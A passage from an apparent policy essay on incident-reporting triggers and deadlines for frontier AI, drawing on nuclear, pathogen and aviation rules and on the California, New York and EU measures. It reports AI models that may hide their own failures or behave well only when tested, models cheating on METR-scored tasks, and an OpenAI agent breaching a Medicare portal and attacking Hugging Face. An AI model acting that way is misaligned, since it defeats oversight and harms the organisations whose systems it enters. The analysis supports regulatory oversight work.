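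A better answer is that ignorance is a reason to collect reports. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from the news, so it misses whatever journalists do not cover. A duty to notify would bring in cases that journalists had not heard of.

Some triggers can also be defined without a theory of how a disaster would unfold. A developer only needs to know how its systems should behave to tell that someone has copied its weights, a safeguard has halted a model, or its monitoring has stopped working. These triggers would make a sensible first list, and the resulting reports would help the regulator write the next one.

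The pace of change in AI is a harder problem. The NRC has spent about eight years on the nuclear industry's petition to cut its list. Reactors change slowly enough that the delay does little damage, but an AI list that took eight years to revise would describe systems no longer in use. This is a strong objection to writing the list into a statute, as California and New York have done, but a weak one to a list that an agency can amend within months.

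Ortega's definition of an incident would update automatically with each new model, because each would come with a new set of claims. But a developer that claimed less about its model would have less to report. The NRC identified the same weakness in 2000, when utilities wanted each plant's own paperwork to determine what was reportable. The regulator would therefore have to specify which dangers every case must address.

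The lack of experience weakens the European risk score more than any other part of the aviation model. An assessor scoring a near collision can draw on long experience of how often cockpit alarms and crews prevent the accident. Nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards around an AI agent, so for some years the scores would be little better than guesses. An AI reporting body could still record which safeguards failed and which worked, and wait to estimate probabilities until it had enough cases.

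### A vial has a location, but weights can be anywhere

A rule about missing material is useful if the holder can notice the loss and someone can then recover or contain the material. A theft of model weights may go unnoticed, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and question whether custody would achieve much even if it worked. Governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI requires no equivalent material, its main techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones. On this view, keeping a model's weights secret only delays its misuse by a few months.

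Several of the works Hatz reviewed respond by proposing to regulate computer chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. This might help a government find out who is training large models, but it does little about the theft of a model. One of those works concedes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Pathogens are a closer comparison because they multiply. The select agent rules require laboratories to keep inventories and entry logs. These records would not reveal a culture that a researcher had secretly grown, but investigators can use them to find out who had the opportunity. Developers could keep equivalent records of who opened the weights and where they sent them. Weights are still harder to contain, because a thief can send them to another continent in an afternoon and store them without a freezer.

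The claim that secrecy helps for only a few months is a better argument for prompt notice than against it. If a stolen model gives criminals an advantage for three months, hospitals and power companies need to know about the theft in the first week. Narayanan and Kapoor include the theft of weights among the shocks that society should prepare for, and they recommend early warning among other measures.

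The sceptics are right that the select agent model cannot work for published weights, whatever the reporting deadline, because nobody can keep an inventory of copies that anyone may download. The AI Alliance, which campaigns for openly released AI, objected that the original New York bill would have given developers 72 hours to report the unauthorised use of weights they had already released, calling this "infeasible in the open source context".

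In its letter against the New York bill, the CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, compared the developer to the maker of an engine that exploded after a mechanic had modified it. The comparison concerns who should pay for the damage, so it does not rule out every duty to report. An engine maker that hears of several explosions can warn the authorities without accepting blame for any of them.

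New York partly addressed this worry. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the governor made clear in her signing memo that companies could qualify their liability by stating what had been within their control. Legislators can also limit the duty to incidents that developers learn about, so that developers do not have to monitor every user.

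California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents only after learning of them. A coalition led by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, still objected that the requirement was vague and would deter open release (CalChamber, 2024). Better drafting can address the vagueness, but the claim about deterrence is harder to judge, because a developer might decide not to publish a model if it expected to spend years reporting other people's misuse of it to the government.

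### The model may hide what it did

An AI model with access to its developer's computers might be able to alter the records of its own failures, which an emergency pump in a nuclear plant cannot do. It might also behave well whenever it detected a test. In either case, the developer would discover nothing and have nothing to report. A year without reports could mean that the models were safe or that one of them had concealed its conduct, and the government would have no way to tell which.

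Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They think developers have large advantages over a deceptive model, because they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They add that how useful this examination is depends on how the system is built and how much developers invest in the necessary methods.

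Ortega wrote in March 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model had produced a particular output, and he expected government investigators to rely mainly on observing the model's behaviour from outside. If he is right, a developer may be unable to tell whether a strange result was an accident or an attempt to mislead. Yet California and New York leave it to the developer to judge whether a deception was serious enough to report.

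People conceal things from regulators too, and the older regimes partly compensate by using more than one source of evidence. Radar recorded close encounters near Reagan National that no pilot had reported. A customer found the live anthrax from Dugway, and a watchdog group obtained the documents from Texas A&M. An AI rule could likewise require developers to keep logs on systems the model cannot change, and require cloud companies and customers to report what they see. These measures would catch a model that tried to hide something it had done.

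Reporting rules copied from these three regimes would not catch a model that would misbehave only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Each regime depends on someone noticing an event or a fault, and there would be no event to log. Developers could find such a model only by testing it, if at all. No form of event reporting would catch this one hazard, but stolen weights, failed safeguards and agents that break into other systems would still produce evidence that developers could report.

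Concealment by the model also limits what just culture can do. A promise not to punish honest errors might persuade an engineer to report her own mistake, but legislators have no obvious way to make that promise to the model.

### What the industry asked for

Trade associations have argued more about the wording of particular bills than about whether AI resembles other industries. Much of their opposition concerned provisions other than incident reporting, such as audits, liability for users' actions and New York's original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The most detailed criticism of incident reporting came from the Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. In August 2025 it told California legislators that the reporting rules in SB 53 were "vague and unworkable".

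The Legislature narrowed the list before passing the bill:

| Incident | Bill in August 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
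| Deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Reaching a danger threshold in the developer's own protocol for the first time | Reportable | Not on the list |

The August bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a copy of its weights even if nobody had been hurt. The Business Software Alliance had objected to that item, giving the example of an employee who briefly gains access to the weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. The criticism is fair, since such reports would waste everyone's time. Legislators could have met it by exempting accidental access by the developer's own staff. They instead required a death or an injury, which excluded most thefts as well as the clerical error.

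The narrower list then spread to New York. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with the California law, nearly word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

The Business Software Alliance also complained that companies could not tell whether California's 15 days began when they suspected an incident, reasonably believed one had occurred or confirmed it. New York's law is clearer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The amended text also starts them when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred.

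It also objected that short deadlines take staff away from dealing with the incident. The AI Alliance (2025) similarly predicted a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" that would distract developers from managing risks. Reactor operators face the same conflict, and the NRC eases it by requiring very little information in the first call. The objection would be stronger against a law that required a full analysis within days than against California's, which accepts a short form.

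In Europe the argument was about near misses. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper, asked the drafters to remove near misses from the code and require reports only of confirmed serious incidents. It argued that the scope was unclear, that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that companies have limited resources for managing risk. The legal point is reasonable, because a code that explains how to comply with an Act should not add to the Act's duties. But that is a separate question from whether near misses are worth reporting, and aviation authorities have found that they are.

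The industry got part of what it wanted. Near misses do not trigger a report under the final Code, but companies must still report incidents before the model's role is confirmed. CCIA Europe said in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code as a whole still imposed a disproportionate burden, and Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Meta refused to sign it.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, and that Google committed to signing while warning that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Anthropic also supported SB 53. Companies that have accepted deadlines of two to 15 days cannot easily argue that prompt reporting is impossible. The industry's objections are best read as drafting advice, some of it good, from organisations that would prefer to report less.

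### Whether rules about danger neglect ordinary harms

Narayanan and Kapoor make another argument that applies to any rule designed around catastrophe. If AI is a normal technology, they write, the most important risks are discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. Legislators have limited time and agencies limited staff, so a law about events that could kill more than 50 people might take attention away from people AI is already harming, who need it more.

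Trade associations take a similar position. Their joint letter against the New York bill, R Street's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), asked for rules on specific misuses of AI and enforcement of existing laws instead of broad regulation of the underlying models.

Incident reporting can cover more than catastrophes. Wei and Heim's framework includes events that violate people's rights as well as those that threaten their safety. A reporting body could accept a complaint about a wrongful arrest based on an AI system's error as readily as a report of stolen weights, though it would probably need different staff to handle the complaint.

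Many ordinary harms, however, are spread across many decisions, with no single event to report. Suppose a hiring system marks down older applicants slightly in each of 100,000 decisions. No single applicant can tell that anything went wrong, but a researcher would find the pattern by comparing large numbers of decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to this difficulty when they contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm. A 24-hour deadline would not help the applicants, who need audits and anti-discrimination law.

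A notification duty also does not prevent a legislature from passing those other laws. A Jotwell review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. The objection is strongest against an expensive new agency that would deal only with catastrophic risk, and much weaker against a short list of reportable events and a small office that reads the reports.

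## Can a dangerous capability trigger a report before any harm occurs?

In all three industries, the discovery of a hazard can trigger a report even if there has been no accident or near miss. For example, a supplier may learn that a reactor part is weaker than its contract specified, a hospital laboratory may identify plague bacteria in a blood sample, or an aircraft manufacturer may realise that a component already in service could start a fire. The August 2025 version of SB 53 would have made a model's first crossing of a danger threshold reportable too, but the Legislature removed that item. Whether to restore it depends mostly on how well dangerous capabilities can be measured and who decides when a measurement should trigger a report.

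### Defects in reactor parts

Nuclear companies report defects under Part 21 of Title 10, which dates from 1977. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements* page lists it separately from section 50.72, which requires reactor operators to report events. Part 21 also applies to firms that build plants or supply the parts on which safety depends, and it can require a report about a defective part before it is used.

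Suppose a manufacturer discovers that it made bolts for emergency pumps from weaker steel than the contract specified. The NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* calls this departure from the contract a deviation. It becomes a reportable defect, even before any bolt breaks, if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard, which means a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in public protection.

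The current timetable is in eCFR's *§ 21.21 Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*:

- the company evaluates the deviation within 60 days of discovering it;
- if it needs longer, it sends the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the deviation and stating when the evaluation will end;
- it informs a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation;
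- the director notifies the NRC by fax or telephone within two days of receiving the information;
- a written report follows within 30 days of the director's receiving it.

Under this rule, "discovery" is the moment when someone completes the first document identifying the deviation, so an engineer's suspicion does not start the 60 days until somebody writes it up. A company that used every period in full would notify the NRC about 69 days after that document (60 days, a week for the five working days, and two more days) and send the written report about four weeks later. A reactor trip must be reported within four hours, but a weak bolt in a pump that is not currently needed is less urgent, and an engineer may need weeks to work out whether it matters.

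The interim report is the part most worth copying for AI. A company that has not finished its evaluation after 60 days must still tell the NRC that there is an open question, so it cannot avoid reporting by never finishing.

Part 21 also covers a company that can't evaluate a deviation itself. A bolt supplier, for example, may not know which pump its bolts went into. If it decides it can't evaluate the deviation, it has five working days to inform its customers so that they can. An outside firm that tests AI models could be in the same position, since it might find a way around a safeguard without knowing what other protections the developer has.

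The written report must state how many defective parts exist, where they are, and what advice the supplier has given purchasers. For AI, this would mean naming the customers that have the model and telling them what to do.

The duty falls on an individual director, who may authorise someone else to make the call but remains responsible for it. The director is excused only if they actually know that the NRC has already received written notice. At a frontier developer, such a rule would make it harder for the testers, the safety committee and the lawyers each to assume that another had called.

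### Plague in an ordinary blood sample

Part 21 concerns products that fall short of their specification. A dangerous capability need not be such a fault, because the model may be doing what its developer trained it to do. Form 4 of the select agent rules is a closer parallel.

A hospital laboratory that finds *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, in a patient's blood must tell the Federal Select Agent Program immediately, even though it has done nothing wrong and nothing has escaped. Within seven calendar days, it must also send Form 4, which reports the identification of a select agent. For many less dangerous agents on the list, the form alone is enough. The laboratory must keep the sample secure and normally has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

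A laboratory that does all this does not have to register. The exemption gives it a good reason to report, since keeping the sample without reporting it would be illegal possession of plague. A legislature could offer AI developers a similar arrangement. A developer that promptly reported that its model had reached a threshold could continue testing it under agreed safeguards. If it did not report, it would be in violation from the day it knew the model had reached the threshold.

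The parallel is weaker on measurement, because no test for a dangerous AI capability is nearly as settled as the test for *Yersinia pestis*. Microbiologists agree on what the bacterium is, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on the same sample.

### The 737 MAX alert that did not work

The aviation rule on product defects, section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), lists 13 occurrences, including fires caused by equipment failure, toxic gas in the cabin, engine failure and the loss of more than one hydraulic system. A manufacturer must report a failure that has caused one of these. It must also report a defect that could cause one, if the product has left its quality system.

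Under Section 21.3, the aviation rule, manufacturers must report a defect within 24 hours, or by Monday if the deadline falls on a weekend. A later version quoted by ARSA (2023), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, has the same 24-hour deadline. But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer "has determined" that the defect has occurred, and the rule doesn't limit how long that can take. Part 21, the nuclear rule, requires at least an interim report within 60 days. Section 21.3 has no equivalent, so a report under it can arrive later than one under Part 21.

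Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Two sensors on the aircraft measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A cockpit message was supposed to warn pilots when the two disagreed. In 2017, a few months after the first deliveries, Boeing's engineers found that the message worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, and most had not. Boeing concluded that the missing message did not affect safety. It kept delivering aircraft and planned to fix the software in a later update, which congressional investigators said was scheduled for 2020.

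On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. One sensor had given a false reading, and an automatic system that relied on that sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. In November 2018, Boeing told the FAA that an alert on the 737 MAX did not work, more than a year after its engineers had found the problem. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

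By Boeing's reasoning, the 24-hour reporting period never began, because a missing warning message was not clearly on the list of 13 occurrences and the company had determined that it was not a safety problem.

An earlier report might not have prevented the crashes. The FAA rated the missing alert low risk when it reviewed the issue after the Lion Air crash, and the much larger fault was an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. But Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, partly because it would have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. A prompt report would at least have given someone outside Boeing a chance to ask why the two sensors mattered.

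In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including the details and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose newly discovered information that would materially alter what they submitted.

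This second duty suits AI well. It applies once a manufacturer concludes that a finding makes an earlier statement to the regulator materially wrong, even if it has not concluded that the finding could cause a fire or an engine failure. Large AI developers already send California summaries of their risk assessments. Under such a duty, if a test in February showed that January's summary had understated what a model could do, the developer would have to correct it promptly instead of waiting for the next summary. The word "materially" leaves some room for the kind of judgement Boeing made, though less than the old trigger did.

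Aviation's exemption for defects caught before a product leaves the manufacturer would suit AI badly. Under the FAA's *Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), manufacturers need not report a defect found in normal production if the product has not left their quality system. Part 21 similarly limits reporting on parts to those that have been delivered to a purchaser. Both exemptions are sensible in aviation, because catching defective bolts is part of a factory's job and the bolts can't hurt anyone before they leave.

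An AI model can cause harm before it is released. An intruder could steal it, or the developer's own staff could give it access to important computer systems months before any customer uses it. A reporting trigger that applied only after release would miss the period when an early warning is most useful. An AI law should therefore treat internal use the same as release.

### A reporting list for unfamiliar reactors

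Section 50.72 covers reactors cooled by ordinary water, whose weaknesses engineers have studied for decades. Its list of safety systems is specific enough to include the hydroelectric units that provide emergency power at one plant, Oconee. Several companies now want to build reactors that use molten salt, liquid metal or gas, and some of these designs have no equivalent of the listed systems. Legislators writing reporting triggers for AI face the same problem, because AI systems may soon be quite different from today's.

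The NRC's answer is Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the agency's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Part 53's reporting rule is *§ 53.1630 Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* (eCFR). The table shows it beside the text of section 50.72 (eCFR).

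| Event | Section 50.72 | Section 53.1630 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Departure from technical specifications to protect the public | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Shutdown required by technical specifications | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have | 4 hours | Not listed |
| Reactor trip while critical | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | Not listed |
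| Unplanned movement, change of state or chemical interaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material | Not listed | 4 hours |
| Seriously degraded plant or barrier | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Condition outside the safety analysis | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Start of a listed safety system | 8 hours | Not listed |
| Possible loss of a safety function | 8 hours | Not listed |
| Contaminated person sent to hospital | 8 hours | Not listed |
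| Major loss of emergency assessment or communications | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The new rule drops five of the eleven non-emergency criteria and adds one. Only two of the five, those covering the emergency cooling system and the list of safety systems, refer to particular equipment. The criterion for the possible loss of a safety function is already written in general terms and would apply to almost any design.

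A better explanation for the five is that the NRC staff already wanted to remove them. In 2024 they proposed dropping six criteria for existing reactors, including these five. At the rates the NRC calculated for 2000 to 2022, the five produced about half of all non-emergency notices. The shorter list therefore combines an attempt to write for new designs with an older effort to reduce paperwork, and should not be read as the NRC's considered view of what matters in an unfamiliar reactor.

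The added criterion is more informative because it describes what happens to the dangerous material, which stays the same across reactor designs. For example, some proposed reactors dissolve their fuel in molten salt. If the salt leaked into a drain pipe and froze there, radioactive material would have moved and changed state, and the operator would have to report it within four hours if the amount was significant. The drafters did not need to know which pipe might leak or which safety system would respond.

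AI triggers can follow this pattern. A rule could require a report when model weights leave the developer's systems or when a model obtains access that nobody gave it. Such a rule would still apply to future models, while one that named a particular filter or a trick for getting past it would soon be out of date.

A drawback of Section 53.1630's general wording is that it does not say how much radioactive material is "significant", so operators and the NRC will have to settle this through guidance or argument. In 2000 the NRC took the opposite approach for existing plants, using a fixed list of systems. A regulator can use both approaches, describing the hazard until it knows which equipment matters and then naming that equipment.

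The new rule also keeps the requirement that a plant report conditions outside its safety analysis. This could be the most valuable trigger for a new technology because it covers unexpected conditions, but it works only if there is a safety analysis to compare them with. For AI, the national security case that Ortega proposed could serve as that analysis.

The new rule also relaxes reporting in smaller ways. Operators must report only "important" information about plant behaviour they do not understand, whereas section 50.72 does not limit the requirement to important information. Presumably the NRC expected a new type of reactor to do many puzzling but harmless things in its early years. Operators may also send four- and eight-hour reports by means other than the emergency telephone line, provided the NRC confirms receipt.

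The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, gave a wider reason for replacing old rules. He said they came from a time when the agency knew less about reactors and had weaker tools for analysing them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. In July 2026, the NRC made a similar argument about fixed limits on temperature, pressure and dose, and proposed letting applicants justify alternatives, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

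The argument also applies to numbers in AI laws, such as the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. But Nieh and the July proposal addressed licensing, where a bad limit can stop a plant from being built. A bad reporting trigger leads only to an unnecessary telephone call, so legislators can adopt a rough one now and correct it later.

No reactor has yet built up a record under section 53.1630, so nobody knows whether the new wording will bring in the right reports.

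### What a capability test can establish

Tests of AI models are better at showing that a capability exists than that it does not. If a model fails to break into a well-defended test network, the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions, and a more determined user might succeed. Developers therefore often cannot say whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

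On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, Reuters reported that month. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, it began giving the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its full cyber capabilities.

Scoring adds a second difficulty. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats if it gets a passing mark without doing the task, for example by finding the answers in the scoring program.

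The highest value is about 24 times the lowest for the same model. If a law required a report once a model's time horizon passed 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far over the limit under one scoring method and far below it under another. Both methods can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't done the work, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense if the question is how much useful work it can do. But a regulator would also want to know that a model can find ways to cheat on a test.

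METR did not regard these figures as robust, and time horizons were never meant to measure danger. A model could have a long time horizon on ordinary programming tasks and still be useless to someone building a weapon. Legislation that sets a numerical trigger has to specify the scoring method as well as the number. Otherwise, a developer can choose whichever method keeps its model below the limit.

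It might be best to require a developer to report a model when any accepted scoring method puts it over the limit, and to include the results from every method. Officials could then see when the outcome depended on the scoring. A rule that used only the highest value a reasonable tester would defend could work for a while, since a needless report does little harm compared with a missed warning. But if that value put every new model over the limit, officials would learn from the reports only that a new model existed.

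A duty to report findings also gives a developer a reason not to test, or to stop testing when the results become uncomfortable. Part 21 partly addresses this by requiring companies to have procedures for evaluating deviations. An AI law would need to go further and require tests at fixed points, such as before staff first use a model widely and before customers receive it. A decision to apply the safeguards for a higher threshold, even as a precaution, should also count as a finding, because it leaves a record that an inspector can check.

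A government that received a report of a dangerous cyber capability could act on it even without the power to stop the model's release. Officials could ask their own experts to test the model, and they could warn hospitals and power companies to fix known weaknesses sooner. The warning would be useful even if the developer never released the model, because other developers may reach the same threshold within months.

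### Astra's dates under the older rules

OpenAI made both statements publicly, so the government did not need a reporting rule to learn about Astra. A less open developer might have said nothing. The dates make it possible to work out when each older rule would have required a report.

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The condition is separate from OpenAI's cyber threshold, and only the two-week deadline is relevant to the calculation.

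| Rule | If 7 August counts as the finding | If 1 September counts as the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 21.3: 24 hours from determination | Saturday 8 August, so Monday 10 August is allowed | 2 September |
| Part 21: two days, if a director has the information the same day | 9 August | 3 September |
| EU AI Act: two weeks | 21 August | 15 September |

Under Part 21, the notice could also have been due much later. If OpenAI had first documented its concern on 7 August and used all 60 days, the evaluation would have ended on 6 October. The next five working days, excluding Columbus Day, would have run to 14 October, and the two-day notice would have been due on 16 October, 70 days after the first statement.

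The evaluation took 25 days, if it ended with the declaration of 1 September. Five working days later, excluding Labor Day, is 9 September. The notice would have been due on 11 September and the written report on 9 October. OpenAI would not have owed an interim report, because it finished the evaluation well within the 60 days.

Customers began receiving Astra on 3 September. A developer could therefore lawfully release a model at its highest danger level and notify the government more than a week later, under either the European period counted from 1 September or the full Part 21 timetable. An AI rule should require notice before release, however many days it otherwise allows.

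The wording of the trigger determines which column applies. Part 21 requires a director to act on information "reasonably indicating" a defect, and a defect is something that "could" create a hazard. A developer that publicly says it cannot rule out the highest danger level has arguably already met that standard. A rule that required the developer to determine that its model had crossed the threshold would not apply until 1 September at the earliest, and might never apply if the developer stayed undecided.

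### An illustration of AI triggers in tiers

The table below is an illustration, and no legislature has considered it. The trigger in each row comes from an existing rule, but some deadlines differ from the originals so that all triggers in a tier have the same deadline.

| Tier | Trigger | Rule it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1: within 24 hours | Unpublished weights leave the developer's secured systems without authorisation, even if the developer recovers the copy | 42 CFR 73.19, theft and loss of select agents |
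| 1: within 24 hours | A model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers | 10 CFR 53.1630, unplanned movement of radioactive material |
| 1: within 24 hours | The developer finds a fault in the safeguards of a model in use that could allow one of a list of serious harms | 14 CFR 21.3, defects that could cause a listed occurrence |
| 2: within two days, and always before release | A responsible officer has information reasonably indicating that a model has reached a capability threshold, including a written conclusion that the developer cannot rule it out | 10 CFR Part 21, notice of defects |
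| 2: within two days, and always before release | An outside tester identifies a threshold capability in someone else's model | Form 4, identification of a select agent |
| 2: within two days, and always before release | A finding makes a risk assessment already sent to the government materially wrong | The 2020 aircraft certification Act |
| 3: within 14 days | The developer has recorded a possible threshold crossing and has not finished evaluating it | 10 CFR Part 21, interim report |

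The first tier covers dangers that may already be outside the developer's control. The second covers cases where the model is probably still under the developer's control and officials have some time to think. The third covers prolonged evaluations. Its limit is 14 days, rather than the 60 allowed by Part 21, because a 60-day wait would have ended more than a month after Astra's release.

The most contentious item is probably the conclusion that a developer "cannot rule out" that its model has reached a threshold. Developers will object that the rule would burden careful companies and spare careless ones, which never write such sentences. Developers might also learn to avoid the phrase. Both concerns have some merit. The law could reduce the burden by accepting a one-page notice, letting the developer retract it without penalty (as reactor operators can), and stating that a notice is not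 an admission of anything. It could also consider the developer's test results as well as the wording of its conclusion. A company whose model had passed most of the tests for a threshold would then have to report even if no one had written the sentence.

The second tier would still depend on thresholds that each developer sets for itself. A government could start the system with these, then publish minimum thresholds for the few dangers it cares about most.

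### Evidence that such triggers work

Before a legislature passes a law, an agency could ask developers in confidence for the test records of models they have already released and work out when each trigger would have been met. If a trigger would have produced a report for every minor update, or none for the models that later caused trouble, it needs rewriting. Astra is a single case in which the developer came forward voluntarily, so it is weak evidence of how the triggers would work with a reluctant company.

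In a second experiment, several independent teams would review the same test records and each decide whether a report was due. If they disagreed as widely as METR's three values suggest they might, companies would disagree too, and the law would be hard to enforce. If nearly all of them agreed, the trigger would be clear enough to use even if nobody could say exactly how dangerous the model was.

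Once a law was in force, the number of reports would be a poor measure of how well it worked, as it is in aviation. It would be more useful to record how long before release each report arrived and whether officials acted on it. A few retractions would be a good sign that developers were reporting doubtful cases. If the agency received 50 threshold reports and never acted on one, the trigger would be too broad or the agency would lack the staff to respond.

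Missed reports would be the strongest evidence. After each serious incident, investigators could find out whether anyone at the developer had known about the capability or the faulty safeguard, when they wrote it down, and why the developer didn't report it. Congressional investigators did this for the 737 MAX, and the gap between 2017 and November 2018 is better evidence about section 21.3 than a count of the reports manufacturers filed. Independent testers should also examine some models for which the developer reported nothing, to look for missed reports.

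The law could also make things worse by leading developers to run fewer tests near their thresholds, or to rewrite the thresholds so that their models no longer reached them. An agency could detect these changes only if it had a record of the tests and thresholds from before the law took effect, so it should start collecting that information early.

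## When should the deadline start, and how short can it be?

A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time that passes before it starts to run. Between an event and the government's hearing of it, there are three delays:

- the detection delay, from the event until someone at the company discovers it;
- the assessment delay, from the discovery until the company judges that the event is reportable;
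- the sending delay, from that judgement until the notice goes out.

An e-mail takes minutes to send, so the sending delay should be the shortest of the three delays, yet it is the main one that some of the rules limit.

### Which delay each rule limits

Section 50.72 counts its four- and eight-hour deadlines from when the event occurs, so on paper it limits all three delays together. This works for a reactor trip, because control room staff are on duty day and night and know about it almost at once, but not for a fault that nobody noticed. The rule also covers events discovered as late as three years after they occurred, and for those late discoveries the deadline can only sensibly run from discovery. For a declared emergency, the one-hour deadline runs from the declaration, which is itself a judgement.

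The select agent rules require notice immediately after discovery, which leaves almost no time for assessment. A possible exposure needs more assessment than a missing vial, which needs little. Texas A&M said it had believed that only confirmed illnesses had to be reported.

European aviation law allows 72 hours from awareness, but EASA interprets "awareness" in a way that lets much of the assessment take place before the 72 hours begin. Part 21, the nuclear rule on defects, sets separate limits of 60 days for assessment and about nine days for sending the notification.

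SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This wording doesn't resolve the Business Software Alliance's doubt about when the 15 days begin. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) removes most of that doubt, because a reasonable belief is enough to start its 72 hours, so a developer gains nothing by putting off a formal determination. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* contrasts the 72 hours with California's 15 days, but the clearer starting point may prove more valuable than the shorter deadline.

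The European Code starts the deadline when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed number of days to report. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that such a provider's duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. The Act requires only that it report without undue delay.

None of the AI rules limits the detection delay.

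### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

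Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, put the total at 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That count runs from 18 June in California to 10 September in Australia. Using one country's calendar for both dates gives 83 days. A one-day difference matters little here, but it is the full length of a 24-hour deadline, so a law with short deadlines should count elapsed hours.

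The detection delay was at most 54 days, and the assessment and sending delays together were at least 29. OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August, which would shorten the detection delay and lengthen the other two combined by the same number of days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Nobody outside the company can divide the 29 days between assessment and sending without knowing when it decided that it should tell Australia.

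OpenAI began reviewing its models' past conduct after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and uncovered the June breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without the July attack, the June breach might still be undiscovered.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks, but the government would not receive formal notice for about another week. Altman may not have known about the breach either. Part 21's deadline for informing a director guards against leaving a company's leaders uninformed.

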